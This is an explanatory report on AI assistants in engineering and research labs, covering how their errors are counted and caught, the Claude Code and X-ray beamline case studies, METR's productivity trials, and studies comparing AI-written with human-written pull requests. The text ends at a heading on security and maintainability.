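# AI assistants in engineering and research labs: their effect on errors and the checking they need

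## What an AI lab assistant does and how its errors are counted

An AI lab assistant is an AI system that does part of the work of an engineering or research lab under human direction. Nearly all current assistants are built on a large language model, a program trained on huge amounts of text to write text and code in response to instructions. Many work as agents, which means that after one instruction they take many steps, such as opening files, running commands and reading the results, before a person intervenes again.

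Whether an assistant makes a lab's work more accurate depends largely on how one counts errors. The same lab can do better on one count and worse on another, even when both are reported honestly, so it helps to decide how to count errors before looking at the evidence.

### Four jobs

Writing code is the most familiar job. In April 2026, Anthropic's assistant Claude shipped more than 800 fixes that cut one class of API errors (failures when one program calls another) by a factor of a thousand, according to *When AI builds itself*, the company's essay on how it uses its own product. The engineer who oversaw the fixes guessed that a person would have needed four years to make them. Probably nobody would have spent that long, and Anthropic presents the fixes as work that otherwise would not have happened.

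AI assistants also review code. On most software teams, a programmer submits a change as a pull request, which a colleague reads before the change joins the shared code. At Anthropic, an automated Claude reviewer now also checks pull requests for bugs and security flaws. In a retrospective test, the company found that this reviewer would have caught roughly a third of the bugs behind past incidents on claude.ai, its chat website.

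Assistants also run computational experiments and analyse the results. Anthropic gives each new model code that trains a small AI model and asks it to make the code run as fast as possible while still passing fixed correctness checks. The assistant rewrites the code, runs it, times it and tries again. Claude Opus 4 reached about a 3-fold speed-up in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview reached about 52-fold in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach 4-fold. Anthropic warns that the speed-up depends heavily on how much room for improvement the starting code leaves. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.3‑Codex* (2026) describes a researcher who wanted to know how much more work the new model got done per turn. The model wrote simple text-matching rules to count clarifying questions, happy and unhappy replies and signs of progress, ran them over all the session logs, and wrote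 a report.

AI assistants operate instruments less often. *Auditable Human-Agent Teams for Autonomous X-ray Experimentation* (Luthra, Pandolfi and colleagues, 2026) describes a team of Claude agents that ran an X-ray beamline at Brookhaven National Laboratory. A narrow beam passed through a thin film of nanoparticles, and the scattered X-rays showed how the particles packed together. One scientist talked to a lead agent, which passed work to four specialist agents. These handled the beamline hardware, image analysis, the choice of where on the sample to measure next, and live plots. The scientist and agents worked this way for more than 50 active hours over three sessions.

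### One task from request to accepted result

Luthra and colleagues kept everything the scientist and the agents wrote to each other during the X-ray experiment, along with the agents' code edits, so we can follow a single task from start to finish. The task concerns the minimum step, the smallest distance between neighbouring measurement points.

Such a task starts with a request in plain language, in which the scientist can ask for the wrong thing or supply a wrong fact. At one point the scientist gave a q value (a position in the scattering pattern) that was off by a factor of ten. The lead agent noticed the error, and the analysis agent confirmed it. The lead agent turns each request into instructions for a specialist, and it can distort the request when it does so.

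After that, the specialist edits a program in a running loop. The programs in the loop exchange small text files. The steering program writes the next position to a file. The operating program moves the sample there and takes an image, the analysis program extracts a few numbers from the image, and the steering program uses those numbers to choose the next position. A coding mistake anywhere in this loop affects every later measurement.

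In the third session, the lead agent correctly confirmed that the minimum step was set to 0.01 mm. But a fault in the code kept the setting from taking effect, so the measurements still fell on a 0.05 mm grid. The scientist saw this on the live map, and the agent responsible for steering corrected its code.

Once this error was in the code, the lead agent's confirmation missed it because a correct setting does not guarantee a correct effect. The scientist then found it by looking at the measured positions. Errors can also be caught at the end, when someone decides whether to believe the analysis. In the same experiments, the scientist noticed that the software had fitted orientations to places with no valid peak in the data, and the analysis agent corrected the fits.

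An error in ordinary software can likewise pass through request, code, review and tests without being caught. On March 26, 2026, Anthropic shipped a change to Claude Code, its coding agent. When a user returned to a session after more than an hour, the program was supposed to clear Claude's older reasoning once, to reduce cost. Instead it cleared the reasoning at every turn for the rest of the session, which made Claude seem forgetful and repetitive. According to Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, the change had passed several human and automated code reviews, unit tests (tests of small pieces of code), end-to-end tests, automated verification and use by the company's own staff. The fault appeared only in sessions that had been left idle for over an hour, and two unrelated experiments helped to hide it. Anthropic fixed it on April 10, after users complained.

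### The terms and the formula

The error rate is the share of outputs that contain an error before any check. The catch rate is the share of existing errors that a given check finds. An escaped error is one that passes every check and ends up in use, in a publication or in a physical experiment, as the Claude Code bug did.

Verification checks whether an output meets its stated requirements, and validation checks whether those requirements were the right ones. The Claude Code bug was a failure to meet requirements. The code was supposed to clear once but cleared repeatedly, so a good enough test could in principle have exposed it. Another of Anthropic's changes that March was a mistake in the requirements themselves. The company lowered Claude Code's default reasoning effort from high to medium because long thinking times sometimes made the program look frozen. The code worked as intended,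 and internal tests showed the expected tradeoff of slightly lower intelligence for much shorter waits. But users preferred the higher intelligence, and Anthropic reversed the change, which it now describes as "the wrong tradeoff". Testing the code against its specification would never have found this mistake. OpenAI's text-matching rules carry the same kind of risk, because they could count happy replies flawlessly and still be a poor measure of how good the assistant is.

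With these terms the arithmetic is short:

escaped errors = outputs × error rate × (1 − catch rate)

As a made-up example, suppose a lab merges 100 code changes a month, 10% of them contain an error, and review and tests together find 60% of those errors. The lab then starts using an AI assistant. Output doubles and the error rate falls to 8%, but reviewers have twice as much to read, and the share of errors found drops to 50%.

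| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Changes per month | 100 | 200 |
| Error rate | 10% | 8% |
| Errors made | 10 | 16 |
| Catch rate | 60% | 50% |
| Errors caught | 6 | 8 |
| Errors escaped | 4 | 8 |
| Escaped errors per 100 changes | 4 | 4 |

The assistant makes errors less often than the people did, but twice as many errors escape because there are twice as many changes. The share of changes with an escaped error is still 4% (10% × 40% before, 8% × 50% now). A manager who looks only at the number of bugs found would see it rise from 6 to 8 and might conclude that checking had improved. To keep monthly escapes at 4 with 200 changes and an 8% error rate, the lab would need to catch 75% of errors, more than the 60% it caught when it had half as many changes to review. If the catch rate stayed at 50%, the error rate would have to fall to 4%.

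There is some indirect evidence for the drop in the catch rate. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) tracked human review in open-source AI research projects on GitHub. By June 2026, reviewers were leaving 36% as many comments per thousand changed lines on AI-assisted pull requests as they had left on pull requests in early 2024, before agentic coding tools were in use. Comments don't directly measure caught errors, however. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026) also notes that AI-written code tends to be wordier, which would lower the number of comments per line even if reviewers were just as careful. But the rate on pull requests without AI fell too, to 46% of the earlier level, and wordiness explains that less well, unless many of them contain undeclared AI code.

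Anthropic reports that human code review became a bottleneck as the volume of code grew. Business Today's *Is AI squeezing entry level tech jobs?* covers a later study by the company of its own staff, which found that agents spend around 80% of their session time waiting for human input. A queue like that puts pressure on reviewers to be quick, though it does not prove that they have become careless.

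### Three answers to one question

Someone who asks whether the assistant reduces error could mean any of three things, and the example gives each a different answer.

The assistant reduced the error rate per output from 10% to 8% before checking, but the rate after checking stayed at 4%. The rate before checking is the right one for comparing two assistants, or an assistant with a person, because it doesn't depend on the quality of the lab's reviewers.

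Users now run into eight faults a month, up from four. This is worse for them and for the engineer who answers the alarms at night, even though the rate per change is stable.

The number of escaped errors per unit of useful work depends on how much the extra 100 changes accomplish. If 200 changes do twice the useful work of 100, the number stays the same. If they do only one and a half times the work, because some are cosmetic or fix problems that other changes caused, it rises by a third. This is probably the fairest count for deciding whether to keep the assistant, but it is also the hardest to get, because nobody has a good measure of useful work in software. Anthropic's engineers merged eight times as many lines of code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, but Anthropic says this almost certainly overstates the real gain. Dividing escaped errors by lines of code would therefore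 understate the errors per unit of useful work.

None of the three counts measures severity. The formula gives a misleading variable name the same weight as a fault that takes down a service, so a lab that cares about outages should apply it separately to serious errors.

### What a lab can actually observe

Labs rarely know the error rate and catch rate needed for the formula, because both depend on the total number of errors, including the ones nobody noticed. Luthra and colleagues identified 392 corrections in the transcripts of the three sessions and recorded which participant introduced each error (where they could tell), which one caught it and which one reported the fix. This record is unusually detailed, but it still gives no catch rate, because when everyone misses an error there is no correction to count. The count also depends on what one considers an error. In 32–41% of the corrections,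 depending on the session, no code or setting had to change because the error was a misread result or a false statement about a setting.

A direct remedy is to plant known errors in the work and see how many a check finds. More often, people use the data their software tools already record, but each of these records captures something slightly different from what they want to measure.

The number of review comments is a poor measure of how many errors a reviewer catches. In classic studies of code review, according to *AI Cannot Review What Humans Catch* (2026), roughly 75% of comments concerned maintainability (readability, naming, structure) rather than functional defects. The share of comments marked as resolved has problems too. *AI Code Review Requires Revision-Aware Evidence of Concern Resolution* (2026) cites a figure of 73.8% for an automated reviewer at the appliance maker Beko,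 but argues that applying a suggested edit, closing a discussion thread and repairing the fault are three different events. Even if every resolved comment had led to a real repair, this figure would not give the catch rate, which is the share of all the errors present that the tool found.

Counting reverts, which are changes that undo an earlier merged change, comes closer to counting escaped errors, since people usually revert a change because it broke something. Meta runs a system that automatically reviews and merges some code changes, and *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* (2026) reports that engineers revert these changes one third as often as others. But the system accepts only changes that already look low-risk, so engineers would probably revert them less often even if the automatic review had no effect. Counting reverts also leaves out faults that nobody noticed.

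Anthropic's catch rate for its automated reviewer, a third of the bugs behind past incidents, covers only bugs that the checks in place at the time had missed. In the invented lab, a tool that caught a third of the errors missed by every other check would reduce the eight escaped errors to between five and six. That would be well worth having, but the figure is not the reviewer's catch rate on all errors, and it doesn't include how many false alarms the engineers would have had to read.

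Many studies of AI-written pull requests use the same public dataset, AIDev. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* finds that these studies still report opposite results on the size of changes, acceptance and review effort, depending on the agents, projects and thresholds each study uses.

### Labs that build AI

AI developers use assistants for the same jobs as everyone else, but their work produces the next assistant. OpenAI says its Codex team used early versions of GPT‑5.3‑Codex to debug that model's own training, manage its deployment and diagnose its test results. Business Standard's *Anthropic's internal Claude usage value exceeds monthly employee costs* reports that, according to a stock-market filing, Anthropic uses each version of Claude to help build the next. The work includes running experiments, producing training data, automating safety audits and writing most of the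 company's code.

The formula takes the error rate and the catch rate as given. That is a fair simplification in most labs, where a bug in a data pipeline may spoil a result but does not make the assistant worse at its job. At an AI developer, however, an escaped error in the training data or in an automated evaluation could leave the next assistant with a higher error rate when it writes code or a lower catch rate when it reviews code, and the damage might show only after the next model is in use. The author and the reviewer of a change may also come from the same model family or the same development work, in which case one flaw could lead the author to make a mistake and the reviewer to miss it.

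## Measuring whether the assistant saves time

The formula for escaped errors has no term for time, but time limits how much a lab can check. If an assistant saves time on writing code, the lab can spend that time on checking, but if it mainly produces more code, the lab has more to check and no extra time to do it. Several groups have tried to measure how much time assistants save, and their results range from a 19% loss to a thirteenfold gain.

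### A coin flip for each task

The 19% loss comes from an experiment on AI tools from the first half of 2025, so the result is dated, but the design is still useful. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) describes the experiment, by researchers at METR (Model Evaluation & Threat Research), a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do. They recruited 16 experienced developers of large open-source projects (software whose code anyone can read and improve). On average, the developers had spent five years on their projects, which contained over a million lines of code each.

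Each developer listed real tasks, such as bugs to fix and features to add, and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin flip then decided whether the developer could use generative AI on each task. When AI was allowed, developers could use any tool or none, and most chose Cursor Pro, a code editor with a built-in assistant. They reported the hours they spent on each task before and after a colleague reviewed the pull request.

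The developers defined the tasks before the coin flip, so AI could not change what counted as a task. Earlier field experiments had counted lines of code, saved changes or pull requests, and found increases of 14–51%. Those counts can rise without more work getting done, for example when code becomes wordier or people split one pull request into three. Randomizing by task also put every developer on both sides of the comparison. With only 16 people, randomizing by person could easily have put most of the fast programmers in one group.

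METR defined the effect as

time change = (average time with AI allowed ÷ average time with AI disallowed) − 1

so −50% means that AI halves the time and +100% means that AI doubles it. Over 246 tasks the estimate was +19%. The developers had forecast −24%, and after the study they still believed that AI had saved them 20%. Experts in economics and machine learning, who knew the design, had predicted −39% and −38%.

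The developers themselves reported the hours used in this calculation. Their reports for individual tasks added up to a slowdown, but their overall impression was of a speed-up. The two can differ because a developer does each task only once, with or without the assistant, and so can't directly see how long it would have taken the other way.

Becker and colleagues examined 20 possible reasons for the slowdown and found evidence for five, evidence against six, and no clear answer on nine. Only 44% of the developers had used Cursor before. Becker and colleagues warned against applying the result to other settings or to later models, and the models have changed a great deal since.

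### The follow-up and its missing tasks

METR began a second trial in August 2025 with newer tools and 57 developers, ten of whom had taken part in the first. In February, METR (2026) estimated that using AI changed the returning developers' task time by −18%, which is equivalent to working about 1.2 times as fast. The confidence interval (roughly, the range of effects that fit the data) ran from −38% to +9%. For the new developers, the estimate was −4%, with an interval from −15% to +9%. Both intervals include zero, while the first trial's ran from +2% to +39%.

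METR calls these data unreliable, mainly because they leave out some developers and tasks. Some developers refused to join because they did not want to do half their work without AI, and these were probably the people who expected the most from it. Of those who joined, 30–50% told METR they had withheld some tasks because they did not want to do them without AI. One developer avoided submitting tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would take 20 hours by hand.

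Leaving tasks out of a trial can hide the time AI saves. In a made-up example, a developer has eight tasks that take two hours each with or without AI, and two tasks that each take 20 hours by hand but two hours with AI. All ten tasks take 56 hours by hand and 20 hours with AI, which is 64% less. If the developer keeps the two long tasks out of the trial, it will show no time saved.

METR had also cut participants' pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably made them less willing to work without AI. One participant finished none of the tasks randomly assigned to be done without AI. Others had trouble reporting their hours because they worked on something unrelated while an agent was running.

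METR therefore thinks that its estimates are probably a lower bound and that AI sped developers up more in early 2026 than a year before. This seems right, but part of the argument rests on participants' reports of their own speed, which the first trial gave good reason to distrust. Developers withheld tasks on which they expected AI to help a lot, but nobody measured whether it did.

### How fast the work feels

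METR then surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April 2026. Its report (METR, 2026) distinguishes speed, meaning how much longer the same tasks would have taken without AI, from value, meaning how much more the work is worth to the person's team. For example, using AI to build an interactive dashboard in an hour instead of two days is a huge gain in speed, but it adds little value if the project didn't need a dashboard.

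The median respondent reported a threefold gain in speed. METR asked about value in three ways, and the medians ranged from 1.4 to 2 times. On one of these questions, respondents also put their gain in March 2025 at 1.3 times and forecast 2.5 times for March 2027. March 2025 falls within the months when the first trial measured a slowdown. The respondents were different people doing different work, so the results don't contradict each other, but the mismatch is a reason to be cautious about the self-reported gains.

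METR also doubts the size of these numbers. Only about 2% of the people it emailed responded. Its own staff, who know about the earlier gap between felt and measured speed, reported the smallest gains in value of any group. Seven respondents claimed at least a tenfold gain on two or more value questions. METR could inspect public work by two of them and concluded that both had overstated their gains.

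Self-reports of time saved can't be corrected by a fixed factor, because people sometimes overestimate the gain and sometimes underestimate it. In an older laboratory trial where every participant wrote the same HTTP server, a small program that answers requests for web pages, those with AI were 56% faster. According to *Quantifying the Expectation-Realisation Gap for Agentic AI Systems* (2026), they estimated their own gain at only about 35%. *Using Biometrics to Understand AI-Assisted Coding Performance and its Perception* (2026) suggests that AI-assisted work feels easy partly because people think less hard. That would explain an overestimate like the one in METR's first trial, but not the underestimate in the HTTP server trial. The wider literature leans towards overestimates. *Fragmented Markers, Mixed Results* (2026), a systematic review, finds that studies of perceived productivity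 are more positive than studies with objective measures or statistical tests.

METR also tried to estimate time savings without asking people. METR (2026) collected 5,305 transcripts that seven of its technical staff produced with Claude Code in January 2026. A language model estimated how long an experienced engineer would have needed for the successful work in each transcript, and METR divided this by the time the staff member had actively spent. The ratio ranged from about 1.5 to 13, depending on the person.

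METR treats these ratios as a soft upper bound because the language model usually estimated longer times than people did, and because the transcripts contain only work that people chose to give to Claude Code. In one set of eight pull requests, the staff member would have skipped about half the work without AI. The person with the highest ratio ran more than two main agents at once on average, while the others mostly ran one. A trial in which people do one task at a time, like METR's first design, could miss the time saved by running agents in parallel.

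### The figures from Anthropic and OpenAI

AI developers publish larger numbers. Anthropic says Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged in May 2026, up from a low single-digit percentage before February 2025. This figure measures Claude's share of the code and is very weak evidence of time saved. An engineer could have Claude write every line and still spend the whole afternoon explaining the task and reading the result.

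The eightfold rise in lines merged per engineer is closer to a measure of productivity, though it probably overstates the gain. In March 2026 Anthropic polled 130 people from its research teams. The median respondent estimated that they produced about four times as much with Claude Mythos Preview as they would have without any AI, on projects they would have worked on anyway. That last condition helps because it should exclude dashboards that nobody needed. Anthropic still expects the true gain was somewhat lower, and cites METR's research on overestimates as one reason.

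OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that by mid-August the company's research organization used 3.1 agent-workdays for every workday of human labour. An agent-workday is eight hours of agent runtime, as eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* points out, so one agent running day and night adds three agent-workdays every day, regardless of what it accomplishes. The ratio therefore doesn't measure research output, although Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*, took it to mean more than three days of research output for each day of human work.

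OpenAI also sorted tasks by how long it thought a person would take to do them. Over the previous six months, over half of the successful tasks in the four-to-eight-hour range needed at least one human intervention. The number of experiments per active experimenter reached a record in August, but OpenAI notes that its computing power had also grown a lot, so agents can't account for all of the increase.

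Anthropic's estimate of how much AI speeds up its overall progress is much more modest. Its system card for Mythos Preview, a safety report from April 2026, put the acceleration "well short of a sustained, AI-attributable doubling" of the company's progress. According to the report, the gain was mostly in engineering execution and less in research judgment.

### How the figures fit together

Suppose a researcher spends four hours a day coding and four in meetings, and then gets an assistant that makes coding four times as fast. Her old day's work now takes five hours instead of eight, so she is 1.6 times as fast at it. If she still codes for four hours a day, she produces what used to take 16 hours. With the meetings, her day's work would have taken 20 hours without AI, so she is 2.5 times as productive by this count, which METR uses in a similar example. Both numbers are correct, but the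 second fairly measures her usefulness only if the extra code is worth as much as the old code was. In *Task Substitution and Uplift*, METR therefore separates gains on old tasks, gains on new tasks and gains in value.

Thomas Kwa of METR did a similar calculation for Anthropic. Kwa (2026) assumes that researchers spent half their time coding before AI, and that research output follows a Cobb-Douglas function, a standard formula in economics for output that depends on two inputs. If the amount of code rises by a factor M, the share of time spent coding was β, and everything else stays the same, then

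gain per researcher = M^β = 8^0.5 ≈ 2.8

The result barely depends on how easily code can substitute for other work, staying between 2.75 and 2.91 across the wide range of assumptions Kwa tried. If other work were a strict bottleneck, the useful amount of code could not have doubled however much coding sped up, and Anthropic's engineers would have had little reason to write eight times as much.

The result depends much more on whether a line of code is worth as much as it used to be. In METR's first trial, developers added roughly 1.8 times as many lines per task when they could use AI, though this estimate is very uncertain. If Anthropic's code has grown wordier by the same factor, the eightfold rise shrinks to 4.4-fold. With a version of the model in which AI helps less with the most important code, Kwa then gets a gain of 1.8 to 2.1 per researcher. His best guess is about 2.5. Some of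 his colleagues at METR disagree with his assumptions and conclusion.

Even a gain of 2.8 per researcher doesn't make the whole company 2.8 times as fast, because AI research also needs computing power. Kwa borrows a rule of thumb from Ryan Greenblatt, in which the pace of research grows with the 0.55th power of the researchers' gain if computing power stays the same:

2.8^0.55 ≈ 1.8

By this rule, researchers would have to become about 3.5 times as productive before AI doubled the pace. So producing eight times as much code is compatible with less than doubling the pace. But the match is not strong evidence for either number, because Anthropic has not published the method behind its estimate, according to Kwa, and his exponents are educated guesses.

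Outside the AI companies, too, the gains in finished products are smaller than the gains in code, and the gap is larger than Kwa's model would suggest. Researchers at MIT and the Wharton School studied over 100,000 developers on GitHub. According to IT Brew's *Do AI coding tools actually make developers more productive?*, agents that edit code alongside the developer raised lines of code by 741%, pull requests by 65% and software releases by 20%. That is 8.4 times as many lines, close to Anthropic's figure, but only 1.2 times as many releases. Releases vary in size, and most of these developers do not train AI models, so the ratio may not hold at Anthropic, but it is a good reason to be wary of the eightfold figure.

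Fiona Chen and James Stratton of Harvard found a similar pattern in the records of more than 700 companies up to March 2026. After companies introduced coding agents, lines of code rose by 30% and pull requests by 23%, according to UA.News' *AI agents increased code volume, not software releases*. The rate at which they closed planned tasks and larger features did not change significantly. Pull requests took 49% longer to merge, and the share in which reviewers demanded changes nearly doubled. Which companies introduced agents, and when, was not random, so other changes at these companies may explain part of this. Still, much of the time saved in writing code seems to have gone into review.

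### Running a trial in one's own lab

A lab can't learn from any of these studies whether its assistant saves time on the lab's own work. It can find out by copying the design of METR's first study and fixing the problems that arose in the second.

A team should randomize by task if it can. It lists every task that comes in over a month or two and what would count as finished, then flips a coin for each task to decide whether the assistant may be used. The list has to include the whole queue, because people who volunteer tasks will leave out the ones where they most want help. A lab has an advantage over METR in this respect, since a manager can see the whole queue. If a task is too urgent to risk, the team should exclude it before the coin flip and record the exclusion.

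Randomizing by person avoids the problem of withheld tasks, but it takes many more people. Three field experiments did this with 4,867 developers and found that those with an assistant completed 26% more tasks, according to Exame's *IA aumentou em 26% as tarefas concluídas por desenvolvedores, diz estudo* (2026). Even with this many developers the estimate was uncertain, and the assistants only suggested code completions, so the figure is weak evidence about agents. People who refuse to work without AI would also resist a month without it more strongly than an afternoon.

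If people run several agents at once, a lab could randomly assign whole weeks to be with or without AI, and compare how much of a task list the team finishes in each. People might save their tedious tasks for the weeks with AI, so the team would need to draw up a separate list for each week before anyone knows whether AI will be allowed.

If nobody in the lab will give up AI, the lab can compare two ways of using it. *(Im)Paired Programming* (2026) compared an agent that wrote code for its users with a chatbot that left the writing to them, on the same web development task. People were more productive with the agent but understood their code less well. The experimenters tested understanding by asking questions about the code and having people extend it without the agent. A follow-up task like this is worth adding to any trial, because poor understanding slows later changes to the code.

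Task time should be measured until the work is accepted. In *Beyond the Prompt* (2026), a laboratory study of ten experienced developers, timing for each task stopped only when the code passed tests that the participants could run but not read. For ordinary work, the measured time should include review and later repairs. In METR's first trial, the measured time included the time developers spent answering reviewers' comments, but not the reviewers' own hours. The invented figures below show what a lab could miss.

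| Hours of human work per task | Without assistant | With assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Writing the code or directing the assistant | 4.0 | 2.0 |
| Author's own checks before submission | 0.5 | 1.2 |
| Colleague's review | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| Author's changes after review | 0.5 | 0.6 |
| Repairs in the next 30 days | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| Total | 6.0 | 5.6 |

The full saving is 7%, but if this lab timed only the first row, it would report that the assistant halves the work. The table leaves out faults that nobody finds within 30 days, so a lab should count escaped errors as well as hours.

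A lab that uses agents must decide what counts as an hour of human work. An agent's runtime uses computing power and can delay a result, but it doesn't take up anyone's working time. METR's transcript study divided the day into ten-minute windows and counted a window as human work if the person had typed at least one message in it. It counted each window only once, however many agents were running. This method misses time spent reading code without sending messages, so a lab that cares about review should add reading time from another record.

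A lab can still spoil a well-designed trial when it analyses the results. It has to compare the tasks as the coin assigned them, even if someone was allowed to use the assistant and chose not to. If the lab moves those tasks to the no-AI side, the groups will partly reflect people's choices instead of chance. The lab also has to account for unfinished tasks, because if people abandon the hardest tasks on the no-AI side, the average time for the finished ones will make working by hand look faster than it is. A reviewer who doesn't know which side a task came from should check that the quality of the work is similar on both sides, since several of METR's developers said that theirs was not.

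Most labs will have too few tasks for a precise answer. With 246 tasks, METR's first confidence interval was 37 percentage points wide. The width shrinks roughly with the square root of the number of tasks, so a lab with 60 similar tasks should expect an interval about twice as wide and could hardly tell a 25% saving from none. The lab can narrow the interval by pooling several teams or running the trial for longer, though a new model partway through changes what the trial measures.

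A lab that can only run a survey should ask about value as well as speed. METR recommends asking managers or productivity researchers, who may judge gains more soberly than the people using the tools. A lab that runs a trial should also ask each participant for a forecast before each coin flip that decides whether the assistant is used, and for an overall estimate at the end. This takes a few minutes and shows how far the staff's impressions are from the measured times, which helps in interpreting the next survey.

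## Errors in software: what the assistant adds and what it catches

A lab that counts escaped errors as well as hours must decide where to count those errors. Most software teams have four records: failed tests, code review findings, reverts, and production incidents, which are faults that disrupt software in use. An assistant's error rate can look low in one record and high in another, which explains much of the disagreement among published studies.

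### Four places to count errors

Most failed tests leave no lasting record. If an agent writes code, sees it fail a test and corrects it, the project's history shows only the corrected version. *Between the Commits* (2026) looked for these errors in the session transcripts of a project in which Claude wrote all the code. On 15 of the 105 occasions when Claude generated code (14%), it made an error that never reached the project's history. Four of these errors were in the program itself, eight were in newly written tests, and three were existing tests that Claude left out of date after correctly changing the program. Counting failed tests therefore overstates the faults in the program, and it also misses any fault that nobody wrote a test for. It is hard to say whether 14% is high because there is no comparable figure for people.

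The number of faults a review finds depends on what counts as a fault. *What is the Difference Between Me and You?* (2026) checked Python code with Pylint, which compares code with a list of rules. The human-written code had 429,247 findings, more than ChatGPT's code but fewer than Qwen's. Without one common group of findings, the human total fell to about 227,000, roughly level with ChatGPT's. Many of the rules also concern style. Pylint flagged one model's classes (bundles of data and functions) 64,279 times for having too few public methods, but a program with that flaw can still run correctly.

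A revert is stronger evidence of a fault than a review finding, but people fix many faults with a later change instead, and they sometimes revert sound code because their plans change.

Production incidents are the measure closest to the harm a lab cares about, but they are rare, often have several causes, and can appear months after the change that caused them. CodeRabbit's *Our new report* (2025) cites an unnamed study in which pull requests per author rose by 20% in a year and incidents per pull request by 23.5%, which implies 48% more incidents per author (1.20 × 1.235 ≈ 1.48). These figures don't separate AI-written changes from the rest, so they can't show that assistants caused the rise.

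### CodeRabbit's 470 pull requests

CodeRabbit, which sells an AI code reviewer, compared 320 open-source pull requests that showed signs of AI co-authorship with 150 that did not. It found 10.83 issues per AI-assisted pull request, 1.7 times the 6.45 per human one. Help Net Security's *AI code looks fine until the review starts* adds that one AI-assisted pull request in ten had 26 or more issues, over twice the human figure. The gap varied a lot by type of issue.

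| Kind of finding | AI-assisted rate relative to human rate |
|---|---|
| Critical | 1.4 times |
| Major | 1.7 times |
| Logic and correctness | 1.75 times |
| Security, overall | About 1.5 times |
| Error handling | Nearly 2 times |
| Readability | More than 3 times |
| Excessive reading and writing of data | Nearly 8 times |

Human code had more spelling errors and was slightly harder to test.

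CodeRabbit has an interest in this result, and its article ends by recommending its product. It couldn't confirm who wrote the code, so it treated pull requests without signs of AI as human work, and some of that "human" code probably came from assistants. If assistants do write worse code, this mislabeling would make the measured gap too small. But CodeRabbit counted findings per pull request instead of per line, which would make the gap too large if AI-assisted pull requests were longer.

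A bigger problem is that nobody confirmed that the findings were real faults. CodeRabbit reported 240 critical issues per 100 human pull requests, or 2.4 each. If "critical" had its usual meaning, it is hard to see how popular open-source software could run, so many of these findings must be false alarms or much less serious than their label. The ratio could still be about right if false alarms were equally common in both groups, but nobody checked that either. The study is decent evidence that AI-assisted pull requests give a reviewer more to look at, but weak evidence that they contain 1.7 times as many faults.

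### What happens after the merge

Assistants look better in studies of what happens to code after people accept it. *Not All Agents Are Equal* (2026) examined 37,623 pull requests by five agents and by people from December 2024 to July 2025. Maintainers reverted 6.1% of the pull requests from OpenAI's Codex, about half the human rate, but quality varied by agent.

*Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source* (Khosravani and Mockus, 2026) compared how often developers reverted commits (saved changes to a project) made by coding agents and by people. They reverted 1.1% of Claude Code's commits and 1.6% of human commits in the same projects. For Aider, the figures were 0.17% and 0.90%. Developers reverted OpenHands's commits more often than human ones, at 1.38% against 1.03%, possibly because they often use it in new projects, where they experiment more.

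Khosravani and Mockus also looked at bug fixes made by people and checked who had last changed the same file before each fix. Claude Code had made that change only a third as often as its share of all commits would predict, which suggests that it introduces fewer bugs.

But *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code* (2026) suggests the opposite. Takerngsaksiri and colleagues checked whether a later pull request fixed a verified fault in the same file within 30 days. Across 218 repositories, the odds of needing such a fix were 1.62 times as high for agents' pull requests as for humans'. If 10% of human pull requests needed one, about 15% of agents' would. Of the fixes to agents' pull requests, 69.6% were written by the same agent.

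That last figure could explain much of the conflict, because Khosravani and Mockus counted only fixes by people. In the example, excluding agents' fixes to their own work would reduce the agents' 15% to less than 5%, under half the human rate (assuming people made all the fixes to human code). Agents could therefore cause more bugs than people and still look better in a count of human fixes. Having agents fix their own work might also lower revert rates, since a developer may find it easier to ask an agent for a fix than to undo the change.

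Takerngsaksiri's result may have its own bias. Agents make it quick to open another pull request, so a fault in their code may be fixed within 30 days when the same fault in human code would wait for months.

Mazloomzadeh, Morovati and Khomh (2026), in *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?*, avoided the problem of who makes the fix. They compared 2,275 merged pull requests by agents with 2,275 by people, all from Python projects. Their method, SZZ, finds bug fixes by searching for words such as "crash" and "broken", then traces the repaired lines back to the commit that last changed them. They split each project's period of agent use into four quarters. In every quarter, agents' pull requests were slightly less likely than people's to have introduced a bug, but the difference was statistically significant only in the last quarter and was negligible even then.

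This is less reassuring than it seems because, in an earlier evaluation, 61% of the commits that this version of SZZ identified as the cause of a bug had not caused it. Such errors tend to hide real differences, so the study could easily have missed a moderate difference in either direction.

Counts of reverts and later fixes also cover only changes that maintainers accepted. After adjusting for project and period, Mazloomzadeh and colleagues estimated that maintainers merged 84% of Claude's closed pull requests and 43% of those by Devin, another agent. Their unadjusted figure for people was about 85%. If maintainers reject the worse half of Devin's work, the rest could be as sound as human code even if Devin's error rate before review were much higher. This is one way that CodeRabbit's result and the better results for merged code could both be right.

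But rejection doesn't prove that the code was wrong. Mazloomzadeh and colleagues summarise a manual analysis of 717 agent pull requests in which the agent's failure to do the task correctly explained only 35.7% of the rejections. *Reviewing Beyond the Change* (2026) cites other research in which common reasons for rejection included duplicated work, failing builds or tests, and reviewers abandoning the pull request.

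Evidence from churn, the rewriting of recently added code, is inconclusive. In *Will It Survive?* (2026), later changes modified 34.5% of the lines written by people, 24.4% of those by Codex and 22.5% of those by GitHub Copilot. The figure for Claude Code was 30.5%, but it rests on 31 pull requests, one of which supplied a third of the lines. Popescu and colleagues studied about 110,000 pull requests and found that projects kept agents' code less often than human code. The *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code* team had earlier found that agents' code lasted longer, but its conclusion changed with the definitions it used. It also isn't clear that long survival is good, since code may survive because nobody uses it or dares to change it.

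Much of this evidence comes from AIDev, the public dataset of pull requests, and covers agents from the first half of 2025. AIDev also has little data on Claude Code, which accounts for 5,137 of its 932,791 agent pull requests, because developers mostly use Claude Code to commit code directly. Khosravani and Mockus found 850,157 commits by Claude Code in a snapshot from October 2025.

### Security and maintainability

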